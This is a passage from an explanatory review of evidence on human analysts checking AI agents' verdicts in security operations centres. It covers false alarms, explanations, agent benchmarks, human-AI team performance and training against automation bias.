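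With the verdicts shown, the team spends about two hours reviewing for each malicious email it finds. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to clear up, the 120 false alarms add another 20 hours, bringing the total to about three and a half hours per malicious email. The review is worthwhile when an average missed email would take more time than that to deal with. If one missed email in 50 led to a stolen account that took 200 hours to clean up, missed emails would take an average of four hours each, and the review would be barely worthwhile. It would be much more worthwhile for emails sent to administrators or to staff who can transfer money, so a team could review only those.

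Review becomes less useful as the agent improves. With a recall of 95%, the agent would leave only six malicious emails in the pile. Analysts would find about three of them in nearly the same number of hours, or about one for every eight hours of review. With perfect recall, as on Bono's original 93 emails, they would spend those hours and find nothing.

To measure its agent's recall, a team has to review some of the closed emails. Reviewing a random tenth of them, with the verdicts hidden, would take about three and a half hours and turn up about two malicious emails. That is too few for a precise estimate from one batch, but regular samples would eventually reveal a serious decline.

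Bono's results support hiding the verdicts from reviewers at least as well as they support abandoning the review. In the calculation, hiding the verdicts catches seven more attacks but adds nine hours of reviewing and 180 false alarms. If a false alarm again takes ten minutes, that is about five and a half hours of work for each extra attack caught.

All the numbers of catches in this calculation are probably too high, because malicious emails would make up less than 3% of the 880 in the pile, compared with a fifth of the control group's queue in the trial. People tend to miss more attacks when attacks are rare. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 30 people each judged 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The group with the fewest attacks was worst at detecting them.

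### When most alerts are false

Analysts can also ignore a tool's correct warnings, most likely because the tool often raises false alarms. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects people's decisions, using impossible-travel alerts much like the one for the Lisbon login. The 52 participants, mostly university students with little security experience, played junior analysts deciding which alerts to escalate to a senior colleague.

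Each alert listed two cities, the time between the logins, the number of successful and failed attempts, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a VPN. Participants also had a playbook with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city. After five practice alerts, they judged 50 more at their own pace. Nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

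Half the alerts in one group's queue were false. For the other group, Layman and Roden report that 86% were false (43 of 50), while Roden's master's thesis gives 96% (48 of 50). Both documents describe the same experiment and report identical average times. The thesis counts 25 real attacks and 48 false alarms in the full set of 73 alerts, while the paper counts 30 and 43. The researchers apparently reclassified five alerts as real attacks after Roden finished the thesis, which affects the results considerably.

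| Average result | 50% false | 86% or 96% false |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, thesis | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Recall, paper | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Precision, thesis | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Precision, paper | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Time to judge all the alerts | 14.0 minutes | 19.3 minutes |

In the thesis, people who saw more false alarms caught more attacks. Roden suggests that they became so familiar with harmless activity that the real attacks stood out. But each of them saw only two real attacks, one of which Roden had designed to be obvious. In the paper, where they saw seven, they caught a smaller share on average than the other group, but the difference is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not settle whether false alarms make people miss attacks.

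The fall in precision looks like clear evidence of harm, but most of it follows from the mix of alerts. According to the paper, the 50% group caught 78% of attacks and judged 75% of all alerts correctly, which implies that it escalated about 28% of the false alarms. Had it judged the other queue equally well, it would have escalated five or six of the seven attacks and 12 of the 43 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.31. The people who actually judged that queue averaged 0.42. The two groups were also almost equally accurate overall, at 75% and 76%. Layman and Roden conclude that a lower false alarm share would make analysts more accurate, but their data mainly show that a queue with fewer false alarms produces fewer needless escalations. This is still useful to the senior colleague who receives them. (The "47%" fall in precision in the paper's abstract is a fall of 47 percentage points,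 from a median of 0.80 to 0.33.)

The median time was about 40% longer in the group with more false alarms, but some of that difference may come from who was in each group. Although the paper describes the assignment as random, Roden explains in the thesis that all 20 students from one class went into the 50% group by mistake. Most of the people who had volunteered individually were in the group with more false alarms. Individual volunteers took 23.6 minutes, much longer than the average participant, perhaps because they were more conscientious.

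These participants kept responding even when at least 86% of the alerts were false, although Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting a device well before that point. One participant reported escalating many doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat. However, escalating had no downside for them, and the session lasted less than an hour. Their situation was very different from that of an analyst who has investigated the same false travel alert every day for months and annoyed the senior colleagues who had to check it.

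Other studies of unreliable tools add little. In *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation*, Cooke (2019) gave 172 psychology students a simulated intrusion detector that was 60%, 80% or 95% reliable, and observed no differences in their performance or grasp of the situation. This is weak evidence that reliability makes no difference to analysts, since psychology students may not know enough about network attacks to benefit from a better detector.

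In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) did see people turn against a tool. Participants in their simulated SOC who got bad recommendations early kept checking and overruling the tool long after it had improved, while others who got a run of good recommendations at the start came to accept almost everything. This is a believable account of how both failures develop, but they report neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. They also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some people could have met the errors earlier than others.

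### Whether explanations help

Security companies often add explanations to a tool's verdicts so that analysts can tell when to trust them. *Survey Perspective* (2025), a paper on explainable AI in security, argues for this partly because different tools give analysts conflicting alerts. Explanations could help an analyst decide which alert to trust. But when a verdict is wrong, an explanation helps only if it exposes the mistake, and a fluent one may hide it.

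In Bono's trial, the aware group missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had marked harmless, even though they had an explanation for every email and knew how accurate the agent was. Bono had made sure that nothing in the planted explanations obviously contradicted the emails, so they were hard to fault. No group saw the verdicts without explanations, so the trial can't show whether the explanations made the wrong verdicts more or less persuasive.

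Rajhans's experiment compared ways of explaining the tool's recommendations. People were most accurate when the tool showed its confidence and gave reasons on request. The more informative versions made people work harder. On a standard workload scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the confidence display at 37.5 and the version that explained what would have changed the recommendation at 58.3. When shown only the confidence display, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details.

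Participants changed their first answer after reading the explanation in 12% of cases when it showed confidence alone and in 23% when it offered reasons on request. Rajhans calls these changes "justified" and takes them as a sign of better judgement. But the count includes changes both towards and away from the right answer, and Rajhans does not give separate results for alerts on which the tool's advice was wrong. The measure of "trust calibration" comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation, so a high score could just as well mean too much trust. The study can show only that some explanations went with better answers overall, not how well they helped people reject bad advice.

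The wording of a recommendation may matter as much as the reasons behind it. Malamas and Koutras report that people accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, even when alert quality was the same, and that some participants cited the tool's tone to justify a decision. The small Australian study of phishing emails found something similar. Confident wording is therefore a risk in a tool that sounds just as certain when it is wrong.

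Laboratory gains may also disappear in real work. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, tried explanation tools with its own security staff and recorded how they used them. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports that the analysts seldom used the explanations and that their decisions were no more accurate with them. Because the explanations were so little used, the lack of improvement may reflect how the tools fitted into the working day more than what the explanations contained.

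*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies with similar findings, in which generic explanations failed analysts who had many alerts and little time. Those analysts wanted short explanations they could act on, with enough context to verify the tool's answer. For the Lisbon login, "this address belongs to the company's VPN" would meet that description because the analyst can look up the address, whereas "low risk, 93% confidence" gives them nothing to check.

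### A proposal not yet tested on analysts

A confidence score might be more useful if it took account of what each mistake costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display built on this idea. The software first calibrates the score, so that about 70% of the alerts scored at 70% really are malicious. It then recommends escalating an alert whenever the score p reaches a threshold:

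p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

The threshold is the probability of an attack at which closing an alert and escalating it have the same expected loss. Chowdhury and Tanvir assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst following it would therefore escalate an alert that was 90% likely to be harmless. Many people would find that strange if they saw only the score, which is a good argument for showing the recommendation beside it.

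The evidence so far comes from a simulation on public network traffic data, in which fixed rules took the place of analysts. One rule escalated every alert scored at 50% or more, another represented an analyst who trusts raw scores too much and escalates only from 70%, and the third followed the proposed threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that the proposed display reduces the weighted error total by orders of magnitude. But a rule that escalates far more alerts is bound to miss fewer attacks, and the weighting favors it heavily by counting each miss as ten false alarms. The simulation can't show whether a real analyst would follow the recommendation or notice when the score was badly wrong.

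One of the proposed safeguards also has no effect at these costs. It escalates any alert with a score between 45% and 55%, on the grounds that such scores are uncertain, but those alerts are already far above the 9% threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir also set out a protocol for testing the display on analysts or trained stand-ins. Such a test should include alerts with confidently wrong scores, because following the display does the most harm in those cases.

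## Whether a person adds anything to a tool that can work alone

Trials of AI assistants show that a tool can help analysts, but finding out whether analysts improve on the tool's own performance requires testing the tool alone as well. For example, in medicine, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Goh and others in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians probably made little use of what the model could offer, but without the score for GPT-4 alone, the model would have seemed useless for diagnosis.

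Most of the security trials did not measure how well the tool performs alone, so the evidence has to come from a study of written summaries, tests of agents working alone, and research on human–AI teams in other fields.

### Incident summaries at Google

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on whether a language model could write the final summary of a security incident, which goes to other staff, auditors and lawyers. Between July and December 2024, 18 security analysts at Google took part in the experiments, which used 50 real incidents that the company had closed in 2022 and 2023. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received everything in each incident's ticket except the original summary.

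In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the tickets and chose between the original human-written summary and the model's. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). The model left out important details in 35% of cases and made factual errors in 42%, such as crediting a support engineer with advice that a security analyst had given. Reviewers noted factual errors in only 4% of the human summaries. One reviewer mistook a human summary for the model's and complained that it contained "hallucinations".

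The instructions may have caused some of the omissions. Google's team told the model to write two or three sentences for a junior colleague and to avoid technical words. Reviewers marked its summaries down for missing technical details, especially on malware, where they preferred the human summary 79% of the time. They were evenly split on phishing and coin mining (hijacking computers to produce cryptocurrency).

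In the next experiment, analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts and wrote 67 summaries from scratch. They corrected at least one fact in 59% of the drafts. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two analysts who had not taken part then compared each edited draft with the original human summary.

| Compared with the original human summary | Preferred the AI version | About the same | Preferred the human version |
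|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone (211 comparisons) | 39% | not an option | 61% |
| AI draft edited by an analyst (150 comparisons) | 77% | 11% | 11% |

The editors may have added less than the jump from 39% to 77% suggests. Nobody compared the edited drafts with the unedited ones, and the two figures come from different judges. The original summaries were also a weak baseline, because analysts wrote them during normal work, perhaps in a hurry, whereas the editors came to each ticket afresh. The 67 new summaries written from scratch would have been a fairer baseline, but the judges saw only the old ones. Part of the 77% may therefore reflect a careful second look at the ticket.

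A judge may also prefer a fuller, smoother summary that still contains an invented detail, and Kramer and colleagues do not report how many errors survived the editing. In a document that lawyers will rely on, the number of remaining errors matters more than which summary judges prefer.

Summarising is the last step of a response, so people had already investigated the incident and recorded their findings in the ticket. Even the "AI alone" summaries depended on that work. The study supports having a person edit a 2024 model's drafts, but it can't show whether the investigation needed a person. One participant valued writing summaries as a check that the investigation had answered every question, a benefit that could disappear if the model writes them.

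### Agents that investigate by themselves

Tests of AI agents come closer to the investigation itself, though some are still far from it. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions about malware reports and threat intelligence. On its stricter score, a model must choose all the correct options and no others (*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, 2025). The questions measure how well a model interprets evidence that someone else has collected.

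*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) set a more demanding test by having agents collect the evidence. The team, mostly from Microsoft, staged eight attacks on a fictional company and kept the logs in 57 database tables. For each of 589 questions, the agent starts from an alert and searches the tables for a specific fact further along the attack. A correct answer earns one point. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for containing an earlier finding on the path, with 0.4 points for the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on.

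Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, about twice GPT-4o's 0.293. Because the scoring gave partial credit, it answered at most 61% of the questions correctly. It scored 0.825 on an attack involving a hijacked email account, much like the Lisbon case, but only 0.491 on a long intrusion by a human operator.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 229 questions about 25 whole incidents taken from training sites for junior analysts. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident correctly, but got every question right in only eight incidents. If its errors had been random, it would have had about a 17% chance of completing a typical nine-question incident (0.82⁹), or roughly four of the 25. It completed more because its errors were concentrated in certain incidents, where one failure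 often caused errors in the answers that depended on it.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 11% of the questions incorrectly and gave up or ran out of turns on another 7%. A supervisor can see at once that an agent has given up, but has to check the evidence to discover that a confident answer is wrong.

### Closing alerts without a person

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents ALERT-BENCH, the most direct test of triage. The benchmark was built by replaying four days of recorded network activity and has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. An agent receives one alert, searches the surrounding logs, and either closes it or escalates it to an analyst.

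Five common agent designs running on GPT-4.1, an older model, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. They tended to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Having an agent review its own conclusion made the results worse. One such review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

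Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that gives separate roles to three agents. The first gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. The second sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The third decides, and it needs stronger grounds to close an alert than the other designs required. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

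AIDA thus gives software the job of independent reviewer, which many teams would reserve for a person. The third agent overturned the first agent's verdict 31 times, each time to reject a false alarm, so the review never caught any attack that the first agent wanted to close. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system.

The high total also depends heavily on the choice of alerts. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing all the others would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both measures. In a real company, broken links and faulty software also cause web errors, so the result is weak evidence of how well AIDA detects attacks that resemble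 ordinary activity. A second scenario gives some support, but it had only 20 attack alerts, of which AIDA caught 19 with two false alarms.

Attacks were also far more common than in a working SOC. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. In the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues mention, about 100 alerts in a million relate to an attack. If AIDA kept the same error rates there, it would catch 97 of those 100 and escalate about 11,700 harmless alerts. Analysts would have far fewer alerts to examine, but more than 99% of them would be false alarms.

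### What the agents did not have to know or do

None of the three studies that tested agents on investigations measures how well analysts do on the same cases. Jajodia and colleagues used the junior analyst as their standard and consulted 14 security professionals and researchers, but they had them rate the questions, not answer them. Without a human score to compare against, eight complete solutions out of 25 could be better or worse than a junior analyst's result. The scores will also go out of date quickly, as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 shows, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can't do.

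The tests give agents more guidance than an analyst gets in a real incident, where much of the work is choosing what to ask. Jajodia and colleagues rewrote leading questions to make them more neutral, but a question such as "Is there evidence of port scanning?" still suggests what to look for.

Agents also lacked knowledge of the organisation. Tsegai and colleagues list account roles, the purpose of each machine, approved maintenance and change records as facts that could settle an ambiguous alert. Three of the seven attacks AIDA missed in the main test had log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number. An analyst would also have needed to know more about what was happening at the time to tell them apart.

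Software could have some of this knowledge. Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting agents to the relevant records, and the news site Verdict reports that Microsoft plans to let customers tailor ExCyTIn-Bench to their own environments. An agent with access to travel bookings might explain the Lisbon login without asking anyone. But if the clerk had gone on holiday and told only a coworker, the agent would have no record of the trip.

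These tests do not address whether an agent should have the authority to act alone, because the agents only answer questions or close alerts and do not suspend accounts. Tsegai and colleagues reasonably recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences, but their experiments did not test whether this review leads to better decisions.

### When a team beats its better half

Other fields have more experiments that measure the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. Vaccaro and others combined 106 of them in a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which Margondai and colleagues describe. It expresses each result as Hedges' g:

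g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within the groups, and the full formula corrects slightly for small samples. A positive g means the person and the AI together did better than the comparison.

| Team compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
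| The better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

People usually performed better with AI than without it. Adding a person to the AI improved results when the person was the stronger of the two, but worsened them when the AI was stronger. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of −0.54 places the average human-AI team at about the 29th percentile of results for the AI alone.

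The experiments behind these averages had very different results. Margondai and colleagues report heterogeneity of 97.7%, meaning that almost all the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate current language models. In their 2026 assessment, Margondai and colleagues warn that the effect sizes may not apply to newer systems, although Goh's experiment with GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

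### What happens as the tool improves

Simple arithmetic shows why a better tool leaves less room for a person to help. Suppose the tool is right in a share *a* of cases. The person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. The change in accuracy from adding the person is

gain = (1 − a) × c − a × s

As the tool improves, the first term shrinks because there are fewer errors to correct, while the second grows because there are more correct answers to spoil. If the person catches half of the tool's errors, the limits are:

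| Tool's accuracy | Share of correct answers the person can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

Microsoft's phishing trial offers a check on this with security data. Counting its planted mistakes, the agent was right on 23 of 25 emails, or 92%. Analysts who saw its verdicts corrected half of its errors but overturned 14% of its correct answers, which works out to 83% accuracy. Analysts without the agent were right about 68% of the time. Analysts with the agent were therefore more accurate than analysts alone but less accurate than the agent alone. This fits the pattern in the meta-analysis for cases where the tool is stronger than the person. Analysts who corrected and overturned answers at these rates would improve only a tool that was less than about 79% accurate.

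Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so reviewing the emails marked harmless can still be worthwhile despite this loss if missed attacks do enough harm. Reviewing the emails marked malicious, as Microsoft's product has people do, is harder to justify. For every 100 such emails, the analysts would remove about nine false alarms and wrongly clear about ten real attacks. The first figure is uncertain because each analyst saw only one false alarm. A team that has people confirm malicious verdicts should check how many real attacks its reviewers dismiss.

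Google's study fits the other half of the prediction, since its reviewers rated the model below the analysts and the combination did best. Both studies are consistent with the meta-analysis but support it only weakly, because Google never directly compared edited and unedited drafts, and Microsoft set the agent's accuracy by planting errors.

The prediction also assumes that people keep making the same kinds of intervention. A second investigator is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first. In ALERT-BENCH, each of the five common designs missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, but together they caught 199 of the 225. Escalating whenever any of the five did would have produced 143 false alarms. All five used the same model and logs, so even modest differences in method exposed many of the errors.

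An analyst can differ from the tool much more than that. Rereading the Lisbon log entries is likely to lead an analyst to repeat the agent's mistake or overturn a correct verdict, but an analyst who phones the clerk learns whether she is in Portugal, which the logs don't record. None of these tests measures how often such a call would change the verdict.

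## Whether experience and training improve the result

An analyst who phones the clerk has to know that the question can't be answered from the logs, and who else to ask if the clerk doesn't pick up. People usually call this knowledge "experience", a word that can refer to four different things.

| Kind of expertise | What it might contribute to the Lisbon case |
|---|---|
| Years in the job | Having seen many travel alerts and how some of them ended |
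| General security knowledge | Recognising that a new inbox rule after a strange login often means invoice fraud |
| Knowledge of the organisation's own network | Knowing that the company's VPN has an exit in Lisbon |
| Practice with the tool | Knowing that the agent tends to treat an empty search as a sign that all is well |

An analyst who joins from a large bank may have ten years' experience and broad security knowledge but know nothing about the new employer's network or its AI agent. Courses can teach security knowledge and how to use a tool, but analysts mostly learn a network by working on it.

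### What security knowledge improves

Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), in *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, tested whether general security knowledge helps people detect attacks. They built a simplified intrusion detector and showed people with and without a security background a sequence of events on a small network. Participants had to pick out malicious events and decide whether the sequence amounted to an attack.

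People with security knowledge recognised malicious events better than novices did and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Greater suspicion alone would have led them to flag more of both, so they must have been better at telling the two apart. They could also distinguish between types of attack, which the novices could not. But their knowledge helped less when they had to decide whether a whole sequence of events was an attack.

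A SOC often needs a person to make that decision. Detection rules can flag the Lisbon login and the new inbox rule separately, but somebody has to decide whether together they mean an intruder controls the account.

Ben-Asher and Gonzalez conclude that accurate decisions also require knowledge of the particular network. This is plausible, but they compared people with and without general knowledge and inferred the need for network knowledge from where general knowledge stopped helping. Layman and Roden go further, citing the experiment as showing that knowledge of the network had the larger effect on accuracy. A direct test would give only some participants information about the network.

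*Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* similarly argues that schooling can't fully prepare anyone for the job because every network has its own peculiarities, so even experienced analysts have to train on the job. It also describes analysts who spend a 12-hour shift learning the context of that day's alerts, then hand over to a colleague who has none of it. It says errors peak just after shift changes. If that is right, some of an analyst's most useful knowledge is only hours old, and a good handover may help the next analyst more than another year of experience would.

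A more recent comparison of experts and novices is much harder to interpret. Saeed (2024), in *Comparing the influence of cybersecurity knowledge on attack detection*, recruited 35 students and 40 security professionals and reports that the professionals detected attacks more accurately. But the students judged ten scenarios involving common attacks such as phishing, while the professionals judged three involving advanced intrusions and previously unknown flaws. The students also worked in a university laboratory and the professionals online. The harder scenarios should have lowered the professionals' accuracy, so their reported advantage is more impressive if it is real. Still, because the groups took different tests, their error rates can't show how much of the gap came from knowledge.

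Both experiments used a simplified detector, not an AI assistant. Rajhans used an assistant, but designed the study to compare ways of explaining its recommendations. Every participant tried all four kinds of explanation in a rotated order, which largely removes the effect of differences between people from that comparison, but not from the comparison between analysts and students. Twelve people in each group is also too few to estimate precisely how much experience adds.

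Microsoft's trials give some reason to doubt that years in the job matter much once staff have an AI tool. Novices using Copilot scored about as well as professionals using it, and in the phishing trial, analysts in their first year had higher recall than more experienced analysts. Other differences between the groups could explain both results.

### Why experience may teach less than expected

People improve with experience when they find out which of their judgements were wrong, and analysts doing triage often don't find out. A colleague may tell an analyst that a login they escalated was harmless, but an analyst who closes an alert about a real intrusion may not learn of the mistake unless the damage is discovered later.

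Layman and Roden gave participants no feedback during the main task because they considered this realistic. Participants still judged alerts faster as the session went on. The researchers suggest that participants had either developed rules of thumb or become tired. A manager who measured only speed would see improvement in either case.

Training can supply the missing feedback. In *Training for the Unknown*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez describe detailed and timely feedback as a major factor in improving performance, because it helps trainees identify the features that matter and form rules from them. These rules may fit the practice attacks too closely, so training needs to include some attacks that differ from the earlier examples, with the answers revealed only after the trainee has decided.

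The share of real threats in the practice cases matters too. Layman and Roden describe an experiment by Dutt and others (2012) in which one group trained on simulated alerts that were 52% real threats, and another on alerts that were 12% real threats. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had trained with more threats caught a larger share of the real threats in this set and raised fewer false alarms, so they had learned to tell threats from harmless alerts more accurately.

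A live queue may therefore be a poor place to learn. If one alert in a hundred is a real attack, an analyst who reviews 12 alerts an hour needs about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts, to see 50 attacks. With a training set split equally between attacks and false alarms, the analyst would see 50 attacks in about eight hours. However, trainees might come to expect too many attacks. Dutt's test set also had far more threats than most real queues, so the benefit might shrink when attacks are rare.

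Dutt's experiment comes closest to a trial of training among the experiments on judging alerts, because its two groups practised on different material and then took the same test, which measured skill rather than confidence. But the simulated detector only raised alerts, without explaining them or recommending a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether better training would help people resist bad advice.

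### Simulated attacks and tabletop exercises

Exercises with simulated attacks can give working analysts more practice and a reliable score. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents software that runs such exercises inside a SOC. The software stores network traffic from different stages of an attack, such as scanning for weak points or taking control of a machine. To create an exercise, it joins several stages, changes the addresses to match the organisation's network and mixes them with ordinary traffic. Analysts investigate without knowing the type or timing of the attack, and the software compares their report with the known facts. A SOC can then measure the share of simulated attacks that its staff detect.

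Rosso and colleagues tested the method on 124 master's students, who worked in groups of about two as tier 1 analysts. After roughly half an hour of introduction and training, they had 50 minutes to investigate two attacks. One resembled Mirai, malware that takes over devices by guessing passwords, and triggered many alerts. The other exploited a flaw in Exim, a mail server program, and triggered only one high-priority alert.

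The researchers randomly assigned groups to use either the detector's default rules or a version with 14% of the active rules disabled. The disabled rules mostly reported policy breaches, such as the use of chat software, which the university did not need to monitor. Neither attack triggered any of the disabled rules, so both sets of groups received the same evidence of the attacks.

With fewer irrelevant alerts, 71% of groups reported at least one attack, compared with 57% under the default rules. The published totals imply that seven groups with fewer alerts found both attacks, but only one group under the default rules did. The difference in detection was statistically significant for the Exim attack but not for the Mirai attack, presumably because a single alert is easier to overlook.

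This experiment had a control group and measured skill, but everyone received the same training, so it doesn't test whether training works. It shows that people with the same training can perform quite differently because of the alerts they see. A manager might respond to a poor result by sending staff on a course when switching off useless alert rules would help more.

The scoring also has gaps. A group got credit for finding an attack if it named the attacker's and victim's addresses, even if it misunderstood the attack. About 70% of the 162 reports concerned neither attack, but students lost nothing by submitting them and knew at least one attack was coming. An exercise for working analysts should count false reports, since otherwise the safest approach is to report everything.

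Rosso and colleagues list analyst training among the factors their software could evaluate. A SOC could send a randomly chosen half of its analysts on a course and then test all of them on the same simulated attacks. If an AI agent processed the resulting alerts as usual, the exercise would also test how analysts work with it.

Tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident, might reveal problems that practice in judging alerts would not, such as nobody on the night shift having permission to suspend an account. But they give little information about triage unless participants have to judge evidence that has a known answer. If organisers only ask afterwards whether people feel better prepared, they measure confidence, which can rise even if the team catches no more attacks.

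### Written procedures

A written procedure can give newcomers some of an expert's knowledge on their first day. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) describe the playbook they gave participants in their travel-alert experiment. They modelled the alerts on those of a university where Roden had worked as a security analyst, and they meant the playbook to reflect how someone familiar with the university's network would judge the alerts. For example, it explained that a phone may connect through its home country even when its owner is abroad.

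Participants still misjudged about a quarter of the alerts. Four of the false alarms that were too difficult in one group involved mobile phones, and Roden and Layman suggest that participants had missed or forgotten the relevant line near the end of the playbook. Everyone had the playbook, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The difficulty with those four alerts suggests that a tool that shows the relevant line beside each mobile alert might work better than a long document.

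The same paper offers a way to choose good training cases. For each alert, the researchers compared the seven participants with the highest overall scores with the seven who had the lowest:

D = (number correct in the top group − number correct in the bottom group) / 7

If six of the seven people in the top group and two of the seven in the bottom group judge an alert correctly, D is 0.57. A value above 0.4 usually indicates a useful test item, and about half the alerts in each queue met that standard. At least one had a negative value, meaning weaker participants judged it correctly more often. Such an alert may be misleading or have the wrong official answer, so an instructor should check it before using it to grade trainees. With groups this small, one or two lucky guesses can change D considerably.

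Procedures can also standardise the investigation itself. In *Give Me Structure*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) observe that tier 1 analysts rely heavily on unwritten knowledge and that their methods vary widely. The researchers worked with a commercial SOC to develop a four-stage process for collecting and analysing information about network threats, then ran an experiment with ten of the SOC's tier 1 analysts. An experiment with working analysts is more realistic than one with students, but ten participants allow only a rough estimate of the size of any effect.

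*A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* describes software that addresses the same problem by helping inexperienced analysts find everything relevant to an alert. Its developers evaluated a prototype in two qualitative studies. Such studies can show whether analysts find a tool useful and where it confuses them, but not how many more attacks they would catch with it. Analysts can also make better decisions with a checklist or tool without learning anything from it, so a test of training has to include cases in which trainees work without that help.

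### Training people for the tool's mistakes

Training against automation bias has to address two kinds of error, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls errors of omission and commission. An analyst makes an error of omission by never looking at an attack because the AI agent closed the alert, and an error of commission by suspending a clerk's account because the agent mistook a work trip for an intrusion.

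Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments with automated systems and found complacency among experts as well as beginners. They concluded that practice alone does not remove it. Complacency arises mainly when people have several tasks competing for their attention, as SOC analysts ordinarily do. They were also pessimistic about preventing automation bias through training or instructions.

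Telling people how reliable a tool is changes their behaviour, but not always for the better. Layman and Roden describe experiments in which researchers told operators that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the operators acted on roughly that share of alarms. If 75% of alarms are real and the operator can't tell which, acting on every alarm is right 75% of the time, while acting on a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Knowing that an agent is wrong in one case out of 20 helps an analyst mainly if they have some way of recognising that case.

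Letting trainees see the tool fail may work better than only warning them that it can. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people in a simulated process-control task, where a decision aid diagnosed faults. Some trainees encountered wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice.

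This result conflicts with the 2010 review less than it first appears to. More checking reduces complacency without eliminating it, and someone can check the evidence and still reach the wrong decision. The experiment was small, but its result is encouraging and suggests that SOC training should include cases where the agent is wrong.

The effect could be weaker in a SOC. Participants in the simulation could check a diagnosis against other system readings, but an analyst may find that the necessary log has expired or be unable to reach the employee involved. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which operators who couldn't verify alarms tended either to obey them all or to ignore them all. Training people to check will therefore achieve little unless they also have the time and access.

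The practice errors also need to resemble the agent's real ones, because analysts who train on obvious errors would learn to notice only obvious errors. ALERT-BENCH showed that agents often mistake an empty search for evidence of innocence, so one training case could include a search that returns nothing because the agent looked up the wrong machine. Another could pair a wrong verdict with a convincing explanation, as in Microsoft's phishing trial.

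Early experience with a tool may also affect how much people trust later ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried the same level of trust to other systems, even less capable ones. An analyst who moves from a reliable phishing agent to a weaker login agent could likewise trust the second too much. But training that shows only failures could make analysts trust a tool too little, so trainees should also see it get difficult cases right.

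### Patriot and Aegis

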